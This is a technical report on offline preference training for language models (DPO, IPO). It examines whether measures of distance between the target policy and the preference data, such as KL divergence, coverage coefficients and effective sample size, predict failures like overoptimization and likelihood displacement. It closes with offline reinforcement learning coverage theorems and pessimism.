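# Distance between the target policy and offline data as a predictor of alignment failure

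## Offline preference training and the distributions it involves

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers train such models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use this last stage to make models more helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests.

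Offline preference training learns from a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand, while online training samples new responses from the model as it trains. In this literature, a policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to each prompt x. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, but the policy that would score best on the training objective may favour responses that the dataset rarely or never contains. The data then provide little or no evidence about whether those responses are good. This is the reason for measuring how far that ideal policy is from the data and using the distance to predict when training will go wrong.

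### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l, where w and l stand for "wins" and "loses". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The dispreferred one tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it.

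To learn from such records one needs some account of how the choices come about. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its true reward r*(x,y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

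If two responses have no gap in reward, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Since the formula uses only gaps, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore show only how the rewards of responses to the same prompt differ, not their absolute level.

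### The objective and its solution

Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The standard objective rewards the new policy for good responses and charges it for moving away from the reference:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

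The KL divergence here is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as π assigns more probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt and divide the objective by −β. Maximising J then amounts to minimising

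$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r^*(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference with the exponentiated reward, where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}$$

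With this substitution, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*_β) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*_β, so π*_β is the optimum. We call π*_β the target policy. It is the policy training would reach given the true reward and a network flexible enough to represent any distribution.

The exponential makes the target very sensitive to β. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than all the others, and the reference policy produces it once in ten thousand samples. At β = 1, the target multiplies that response's odds by about 2.7, so it stays rare. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the response makes up roughly 69% of the target's output. A dataset with two responses per prompt, both sampled from the reference, would include it for about one prompt in 5,000.

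### From the target to the DPO and IPO losses

Rafailov and colleagues then ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels from the difference. What remains expresses the probability of each human choice through the policy alone. Put a trainable policy π in place of the target, maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

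$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) acts as the policy's implicit reward for a response. Each gradient step pushes up the log probability of the preferred response y_w and pushes down that of the rejected response y_l, with the most weight on pairs where y_l has the higher implicit reward. DPO needs no separate reward model or fresh samples, and it often works well. On a Reddit summarization task, its summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 57% for the online method PPO (proximal policy optimization).

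Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, spotted a difficulty with this. If y_w always beats y_l, the Bradley–Terry model fits only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives y_l zero probability however large β is. With a single label per pair, every pair in the dataset looks like this. Their alternative, identity preference optimization or IPO, swaps the logarithm for a square:

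$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

IPO gives the gap a finite goal, 1/(2β), and a larger β does keep the policy closer to the reference. It also replaces r*(x,y) in the target policy with the probability that y beats a random response from the source of the data.

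### Four distributions

Discussions of offline training often run together distributions that need separate names.

| Distribution | What it is | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| μ, the data distribution | The source of the responses in the dataset | Before training, but often only through its samples |
| π_ref, the reference policy | The model at the start of training, to which the penalty ties the new one | Before training |
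| π*_β, the target policy | The maximiser of true reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref | In principle before training, but it depends on the unknown r* |
| π̂, the learned policy | The model that training actually returns | After training |

In the textbook version of DPO, μ and π_ref are the same. Developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy, have people compare them, and train on the result. But most developers would rather reuse a public dataset, in which case μ and π_ref differ. For the summarization task above, people compared samples from a different, though similarly trained, model. For Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, an unknown large model wrote the responses. To reduce the mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses and used that as the reference. This probably helps, but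 it ignores the dispreferred responses, which also come from μ.

Earlier theoretical work also differs on whether μ and π_ref are identical, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*. Their own theorems on DPO assume the two are identical. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues keep the two separate, but their proof that IPO has a unique solution requires both to give nonzero probability to the same set of responses.

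The target coincides with the reference only in the limit of very large β, or when all responses to a prompt are equally good. The learned policy π̂ equals π_ref at the first step of training and then moves away from it. A dataset sampled from π_ref is therefore "on-policy", meaning sampled from the model being trained, only at the start, and becomes less so with every update. The usual claim that DPO is equivalent to online training assumes that π̂ eventually reaches π*_β. Song and colleagues object that this would require an implicit reward that is correct for every response. Supervised learning on a dataset only gives a reward that is accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

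### What the data leave undetermined

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the gap with a three-response example. Let π_ref give equal probability to y₁, y₂ and y₃, and let μ produce only y₁ and y₂, each half the time. The IPO loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂). If y₁ always beats y₂ and β = 0.5, the loss reaches its minimum whenever this ratio is e, or about 2.72. A policy with probabilities 0.73, 0.27 and 0 meets this condition. So does one with probabilities 0.0073, 0.0027 and 0.99, which almost always answers with y₃, a response that was never compared. DPO also gives these two policies equal loss, because its loss too contains only ratios between responses in the data.

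The KL penalty that the derivation started from does not determine the probability of y₃, because it averages over the policy's own responses and an offline method never samples any. Song and colleagues write that offline losses enforce the regularization only under the data distribution. In a real network the probability of y₃ would still move, because all responses share the same parameters, and the direction would depend on how the network generalises. For example, Song and colleagues construct a case where DPO can raise the probability of the best response even though the dataset doesn't contain it.

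Online methods handle y₃ differently, even when they start from the same comparisons. The usual procedure has two stages. The first fits a reward model to the dataset with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. In the second, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty applies to those fresh samples. If the policy drifts towards y₃, it starts producing y₃, and each of those samples receives a score and a penalty. The reward model's score for y₃ is still a guess, possibly a bad one. But with a bounded score and a penalty on every sample, the objective has a single optimum, where the policy answers y₃ 99% of the time only if the score for y₃ is high enough to offset the penalty.

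Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolate the sampling step by running IPO offline and online with the same loss. The offline version uses responses from a fixed dataset, while the online version samples them from the current policy and ranks them with a preference model trained on that same dataset. The online version generally did better for the same KL divergence from the starting model. It is a little odd that using a reward model helps, since it adds no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers an explanation for tasks where judging a response is easier than producing one: a relatively simple reward model is enough for these tasks, and using one narrows the search to policies that are optimal under some simple reward model.

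### What counts as failure

The simplest failure is a model that gives worse responses than the reference policy did. Researchers usually measure quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, often another language model, prefers the model's response to a baseline. The baseline is often a human-written answer from the dataset, so a falling win rate does not by itself show that the model has become worse than the reference policy.

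Overoptimization is a fall in true quality while the training objective keeps improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for methods with an explicit reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to track true quality while optimizing against an imperfect copy. Offline methods don't use such a copy, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern for DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC. As the policy moved away from the reference, its win rate rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. An overoptimized model is past its best point but may still beat the reference.

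In likelihood displacement, the preferred responses lose probability during training. This can happen because the loss still falls as long as the dispreferred responses lose even more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the displacement benign when the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never"; the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. In the 2024 overoptimization experiments, however, win rates first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and worsened only past a threshold, which is a reason not to treat every such decline as damage. This report counts displacement as a failure when the probability moves to bad responses.

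A learned policy can also produce output unlike anything in the dataset, as the policy that nearly always answers y₃ does. This overlaps with the other failures but is distinct from them, since an unfamiliar response may be a good one. A model can also lose safe behaviour it had before. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO purely to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. An average quality score over ordinary prompts could easily miss this drop.

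### The question

Before training, a developer has a dataset, a reference policy and a chosen β. Target distance is any measure of how far π*_β lies from μ. The most common kind, the coverage coefficient, averages the ratio of the two probabilities over the target's responses. After training, the developer can test π̂ for each of the failures above. The question is whether a larger target distance, known before training, predicts more frequent or more severe failures.

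Realised drift, usually measured as KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref), is how far training has moved the model from the reference policy. It can't be computed until the run is under way, so even a strong relation between drift and quality would only help in deciding when to stop a run. β is known in advance, and a smaller β does move the target policy further from the reference. But β also changes the loss and therefore the course of training, so evidence that came only from varying β would not show that the distance between the target policy and the offline data has predictive value of its own. A better test compares datasets at the same β.

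The distance is also hard to measure in practice because the target policy depends on the true reward. Measuring it before training requires an estimate of that reward, typically from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons whose adequacy is in doubt. The estimate tends to be least reliable for responses far from the data, which are the ones that determine whether the distance is large.

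## How the distance is measured

Almost every measure of target distance starts from the density ratio π*_β(y|x)/μ(y|x), which is how many times more often the target policy gives a response than the source of the data does. Each possible response has its own ratio, and the measures differ in how they combine these ratios into a single number. The choice of measure matters because the same two policies can be nearly identical on one and very far apart on another. In the textbook case, the data come from the reference policy, so μ = π_ref.

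### Measures built on the density ratio

The KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, isn't symmetric, so there are two versions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The version on the left, reverse KL, averages over the target's responses and grows when the target gives high probability to responses that are rare in the data. The version on the right, forward KL, averages over the data's responses and grows when the target gives very low probability to responses that the data contain. Reverse KL is more relevant because those low-probability responses aren't a coverage problem, since a preference dataset needs some bad answers to compare with the good ones. It is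 also harder to estimate because, as Song and colleagues point out, it requires samples from the policy itself, whereas forward KL requires only samples from the fixed distribution.

The coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself, without the logarithm:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]$$

C equals 1 when π and μ agree and has no upper limit. Many guarantees for offline training depend on it, and researchers in offline reinforcement learning also call it a concentrability coefficient. Because C omits the logarithm used in KL, it is far more sensitive to extreme ratios. A ratio of a million counts as about 14 in the KL average and as a million in the C average.

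The coverage coefficient carries the same information as the χ² divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define that divergence as

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Expanding the square leaves half of E_μ[(π/μ)²] − 1. Averaging the squared ratio over μ gives the same result as averaging the plain ratio over π, so

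$$C^{\pi}=1+2\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

Statisticians often leave out the factor ½, and C^π is then 1 plus the divergence. Divergence figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both papers use the same convention.

The maximum density ratio is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, interpret it as roughly the number of responses one must draw from π_ref to get a high reward by chance. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns by sampling from the model needs about that many samples or exp(R/β), whichever is smaller, where rewards range from 0 to R. The exp(R/β) term appears because the target can't multiply any response's probability by more than that factor. The maximum is the most conservative of these measures,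 and a single response can determine it even if the target almost never gives that response.

These quantities always fall in the same order:

$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\big)\;\le\;C^{\pi}\;\le\;\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

The KL for a set of prompts is the average over those prompts. A small maximum guarantees that C and KL are also small, but a small KL guarantees much less.

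### A worked example

Suppose π_ref produces one excellent response to some prompt 1% of the time. That response has reward 1, and every other response has reward 0. The target policy multiplies the odds of the excellent response by exp(1/β), which gives the following values, with KL in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| β | Target's probability of the excellent response | Reverse KL | Forward KL | C | Maximum ratio |
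|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 36.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 5.30 | 99.1 | 99.6 |

At β = 1 the target barely differs from the data, and at β = 0.1 it gives the excellent response almost every time. As β falls further, C and the maximum ratio approach 100, because a response with probability 0.01 can't become more than 100 times as likely. Reverse KL approaches log 100, about 4.6. Forward KL grows without limit, because the target gives less and less probability to the other 99% of the data. That growth is misleading here, since the data contain the excellent response as often as before.

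Reverse KL and C rank these three targets in the same order, but they can disagree when a target gives a little probability to a response that the data almost never contain. For example, suppose a target gives probability 0.01 to a response whose reference probability is 10⁻¹², and otherwise matches the reference. (A reward advantage of 1 produces such a target at β ≈ 0.043.) The density ratio of that response is 10¹⁰. It adds 0.01 × log(10¹⁰), or 0.23, to the KL, and the other responses subtract 0.01, for a total of about 0.22 nats. This is roughly a tenth of the KL at β = 0.2 in the table, but C is about 0.01 × 10¹⁰ = 10⁸, compared with 36 at β = 0.2. Song and colleagues show more generally that a target with a KL of ε can still have a density ratio of around exp(ε/π(y|x)), which is very large when π(y|x) is small compared with ε.

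A low KL limits how much of the target's output the data cover badly, but not how badly they cover it. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the coverage profile, the share of a policy's responses whose density ratio is at least N, and prove that it is at most KL/(log N − 1). With a KL of 0.22, at most 1.7% of the target's responses can have a ratio above a million, and in the example 1% do. KL is the average of the log ratio, while the profile describes its upper tail, so the two can move differently. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and compared them with the training distribution, KL improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted better than KL whether at least one of N sampled answers would be correct.

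A huge C can accompany a small loss. In the example, a learner that never discovered the rare response would lose only 0.01 in expected reward, because the target gives that response 1% of the time. A C of 10⁸ means that reward estimates may be badly wrong on part of the target's output, but it doesn't measure how much reward is at stake there. The bigger danger is an estimate that is too high, because the learned policy could then give such a response far more often than the target does.

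### Coverage in feature space

Using density ratios amounts to assuming that a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third. This is too pessimistic, because neural networks generalise. If the reward is a weighted sum of features φ(x,y) of the response, such as its length or politeness, the data need enough variation in those features, and it matters little whether they contain the target policy's exact words.

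Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, make this precise through the feature covariance, the matrix V(π) that records how features vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Their coefficient is the smallest C for which

$$V(\pi^*_\beta)\preceq C\cdot V(\mu)$$

The inequality means that the target's responses vary at most C times as much as the data's in every direction of feature space. This coefficient never exceeds the maximum density ratio and can be far smaller. For instance, a single feature with values between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 under any policy. If its variance in the data is 0.2, the coefficient is at most 1.25, even if the maximum density ratio is 10 billion.

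The coefficient can mislead if the features omit something the true reward depends on. For example, if the reward also depends on factual accuracy but the features record only length and tone, the coefficient can be close to 1 while the data contain no useful evidence about accuracy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines coverage more generally, relative to a class of candidate reward functions. For linear rewards, its coefficient reduces to a comparison of covariances like the one above. Under either definition, the distance depends on the developer's assumptions about the reward as well as on the two policies.

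### Sequence length and averaging over prompts

A response is a sequence of tokens, and its density ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so small differences compound. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example with binomial distributions that applies directly. A response might consist of 100 independent tokens, each either A or B, with A appearing 50% of the time in the data and 70% of the time under the target. Each token adds 0.082 nats to the KL, for a total of 8.2, and multiplies C by 1.16, for a total of 2.8 million. Doubling the length doubles the KL to 16.5 and squares C, to nearly 8 trillion.

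Comparing C between a dataset of short answers and one of long answers would therefore mostly measure the difference in length. Taking log C helps because, like KL, it grows in proportion to length in this example. Dividing by the number of tokens also adjusts for length, but it can hide an important gap. Whether a model refuses a request may depend on the first few words of its response. If a response has a log ratio of 23 at the first token and 0 at the other 199, the average is only 0.115 per token.

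Real text need not behave like independent coin flips, and coverage doesn't have to collapse as responses get longer. In Chen and colleagues' graph task, KL at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, but the share of responses above a given density ratio did not grow. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, the running time of methods that explore token by token can depend on a token-level ratio instead of the sequence-level one.

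Averaging over prompts raises a similar problem. Researchers normally report one KL for a whole collection of prompts. Suppose 999 prompts out of 1,000 match perfectly and the last one has the hidden gap from the worked example. The average KL is 0.0002 nats, so the gap is easy to miss. The average C is about 100,000, so the gap seems to affect every prompt, even though the median C is 1. Reporting the spread across prompts would prevent both misreadings. This is especially important for safety training, because requests that a model should refuse may be a small part of the collection.

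### Estimating the distance before training

The target is π_ref reweighted by exp(r*/β), so a developer can study it without training anything. The procedure borrows from importance sampling, a technique that reweights samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another. For each prompt, draw N responses from π_ref, score them with a reward model r̂, and compute

$$w_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y_i)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \hat C=\frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}$$

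The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are the same and falls to about 1 when a single response holds nearly all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show why it is about N/C. The exact coefficient is the average of w² under π_ref divided by the square of the average of w, and the formula above uses sample averages instead. The unknown constant Z(x) cancels. The constant that Bradley–Terry comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt also cancels, as long as weights from different prompts are not pooled.

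In the worked example at β = 0.1, 1,000 samples would contain about ten copies of the excellent response, each with a weight of 22,000, and 990 others with a weight of 1. The effective sample size is then about 10 and Ĉ is about 99, which is correct.

With eight samples, there is a 92% chance that none of them is the excellent response. In that case all the weights equal 1, the effective sample size is 8 out of 8, and Ĉ is 1, which would indicate a perfect match. Even if the excellent response turns up once, Ĉ only reaches 8. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that the effective sample size always lies between 1 and N and depends only on the weights of the samples drawn, so Ĉ can never exceed the number of samples. For the response with reference probability 10⁻¹², even a million samples would almost certainly give Ĉ = 1 when the true value is 10⁸.

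Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example of this in which the sampling distribution is uniform over a million responses, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample of 1,000 misses the special response 99.9% of the time. The sampled weights are then all equal, so Ĉ is 1 instead of 250,000. They call it "fundamentally flawed" to judge importance sampling by a variance computed from the same samples, and they expect similar trouble for KL estimates computed this way. A large effective sample size therefore does little to rule out a problem, though a small one is still a warning.

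Published results differ somewhat on how many samples are needed. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that well over C samples are enough to estimate the average of any bounded quantity under the target, and that in some limiting cases well under C samples are too few. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that about exp(KL) samples, which can be far fewer than C, are necessary and sufficient when the log ratios cluster around their mean. In the 100-token example, exp(KL) is about 3,700 and C is 2.8 million. Much of that C comes from very rare sequences with enormous ratios, which a typical estimate doesn't need. Neither number is known in advance, so neither result can be used to confirm that a given sample was large enough.

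A developer who has a good response from another source, such as a person or a stronger model, can use it to partially check whether the samples cover the target. The response's probability under π_ref is easy to compute. If that probability times exp(r̂/β) is large compared with the average weight of the samples, the samples have missed an important part of the target.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of sampling. Its method trains models on maths problems with checkable answers, so the true reward is available. To estimate β log Z(x) for each problem, it draws eight responses from π_ref and averages exp(r/β). The estimate uses β = 1/2 because this makes it smoother, although training uses β = 0.001. At 0.001, a single correct answer among the eight would move the estimate from 0 to nearly 1. The trained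 models were about as accurate as those from PPO, so the smoother estimate is good enough for training. If it were used to measure target distance, however, it would give the distance to a different and much closer target. The algorithm can also discard problems on which all eight answers are wrong, and on those problems Ĉ equals 1 however far away the target is.

Even with unlimited sampling, the true reward would still be unknown. The exponential magnifies any error in r̂, so at β = 0.1 an error of 0.3 changes a weight by a factor of 20. If the reward model scores the excellent response 0.5 instead of 1, the estimated C at β = 0.1 drops from 99 to 36, the value in the table for β = 0.2. Huang and colleagues face the same problem when choosing β, because the best value depends on the coverage coefficients and true rewards of policies, which are both unknown.

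The procedure measures the distance to the policy that would be optimal if r̂ were correct. This distance is useful for a two-stage method that then trains against r̂, because training aims at that policy. A developer using DPO would have to fit a reward model just for the measurement.

### When the data come from another source

If μ differs from π_ref, the formula for the coverage coefficient gains a correction factor:

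$$C^{\pi^*_\beta}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[w(y)^2\,\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w(y)]\right)^2}$$

Measuring the distance requires μ(y|x), the probability that the source of the data would have produced each response. A developer can compute μ if one openly available model wrote the whole dataset, but not if people or an undisclosed model wrote the responses. Chen and colleagues stress that KL and the coverage profile are in general impossible to estimate when μ is unknown. The developer can instead fit a model to the dataset and use its probabilities, but they will be least reliable for responses that the dataset lacks.

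A large enough β brings C down to 1 if μ = π_ref. Otherwise, it only brings the target policy close to π_ref, which may be far from the data. For example, if π_ref gives a particular response half the time and μ gives it once in a thousand, C stays at about 250 however large β is.

Data from a different source can also lower C. If a stronger model had written the data for the worked example and given the excellent response half the time, C at β = 0.1 would fall from 99 to 2. Kim and colleagues accordingly note that when another model supplied the responses, the coverage term in their lower bound for offline learning has to refer to that model instead of the reference policy.

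There is an easier measurement, the average probability of the dataset's responses under π_ref. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, use it to describe how well the data overlap with the reference policy, which they treat separately from how well high-reward responses do. Since long responses have tiny probabilities, the logarithm is more practical:

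$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Calculating the average log probability of the data under the reference policy requires no reward model, no new samples and no knowledge of μ. But a low value can simply mean that the responses are long or varied. The target doesn't appear in the formula, so in the worked example the value is the same at every β. The value can even fall when the data move closer to the target. If there is only one alternative to the excellent response, switching to the stronger model's data lowers the average from −0.06 to −2.3, because the new data are further from the reference policy, even though they are much closer to the target.

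## Coverage in offline reinforcement learning: theorems and tests on measured datasets

The coverage coefficient comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent, such as a game-playing program, takes a series of actions and collects rewards. Each action affects the situation, or state, the agent faces next. In offline RL, the agent learns from a log of earlier behaviour and can't try anything new. Researchers in that field were studying the mismatch between the log and the desired policy long before DPO existed, and some measured the coverage of their datasets and compared it with training results.

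### How error spreads from the data to other states

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, analysed a method that estimates the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts optimally. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. In each round, the method samples states from a distribution μ. For each state, it uses its current estimates to calculate the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state for each action, and keeps the highest total. It then fits a function to these totals. The final policy takes the action that looks best under the last fit.

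The fit is accurate on average over μ, but the final policy may spend its time in other states. Let ν be the distribution of states it visits and e(s) the size of the error at state s. If no state is more than C times as common under ν as under μ, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}[e(s)]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\nu(s)}{\mu(s)}\,e(s)\right]\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[e(s)]$$

With C = 50, an average error of 0.01 on the data could become an average error of 0.5 where the policy goes. This C is a concentrability coefficient based on the maximum density ratio. Since the method's policy changes from round to round, Munos and Szepesvári take the worst case over every sequence of policies. They find the largest density ratio the agent can produce after m steps, average it over m with weights that depend on γ, and call the result C_ρ,μ, where ρ is the distribution of starting states. When the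 fit minimises squared error, their main theorem gives, with high probability,

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{C_{\rho,\mu}}\;d\;+\;\varepsilon$$

Here d is the function class's worst average error over μ in representing an updated version of one of its members. More samples and more rounds shrink ε but not d. The first factor is 180 at γ = 0.9 and about 19,800 at γ = 0.99, so a long horizon can amplify errors even when coverage is perfect.

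The theorem assumes a simulator that can produce a transition from any state, which lets the researcher choose μ. In offline RL the log determines μ, so covering every policy becomes a very strong requirement, which text data cannot meet in practice. If there are K possible responses, any μ gives some response a probability of at most 1/K, and a policy that always gives that response has a density ratio of at least K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, K is about 10⁴⁷⁰.

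### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

Even plentiful data on the best policy may not be enough, because a learner doesn't know which policy is best and poorly covered alternatives can look better than they are. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent chooses once among several actions. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other action gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 0.25. Suppose a log of 1,000 records contains the best action 990 times and ten others once each. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward of 1 on its only trial. A learner that picks the highest average then chooses such an action and gets, on average, half the best action's reward.

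Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the estimation errors and the choice of action. They separate it from the intrinsic uncertainty about the optimal policy's own actions, which no method can remove. Pessimism removes the spurious part by subtracting a penalty from each estimate that is larger where data are scarcer. In the bandit, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

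$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\left\{\hat r(a)-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}\right\}$$

where r̂(a) is the average observed reward, N(a) is the number of times the action appears, A is the number of actions and δ is a small allowed probability of error. With δ = 0.001, the lucky action's score drops from 1 to about −1.2, and the best action's only from 0.5 to 0.43. The learner now chooses correctly.

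The coverage condition involves only the best action a*, through C* = 1/μ(a*). This is the maximum density ratio for a policy that always takes a*, and it also equals the average ratio C^π from the previous section. For a log of N records, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\big]\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(2NA)}{N}}$$

The log contains the best action about N/C* times, so the bound is roughly the error of an average over those records. At C* = 100, a log of 100,000 records contains about 1,000 of them. Halving the loss takes about four times as many records, and keeping the loss the same when C* doubles takes about twice as many. The bound doesn't depend on how well the log covers the other actions. The same argument works for any fixed action that the data cover, optimal or not. This matters for preference training because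 its target policy is a compromise between reward and closeness to π_ref.

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to sequences of actions. Their pessimistic method's return falls short of the optimal policy's by at most twice the total uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. This bound requires no coverage assumption, but it is loose if the data miss that path, because the uncertainty there is large.

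Pessimism isn't always the best choice. If the best action makes up more than half the log (C* below 2), copying the most frequent action gives an error that falls exponentially with N, but above 2, copying can fail completely. So even in this small problem, the error at a given distance depends on the algorithm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that pessimism is close to optimal at every value of C* when there are two or more states in which to choose an action, which is the closest analogue of having several prompts.

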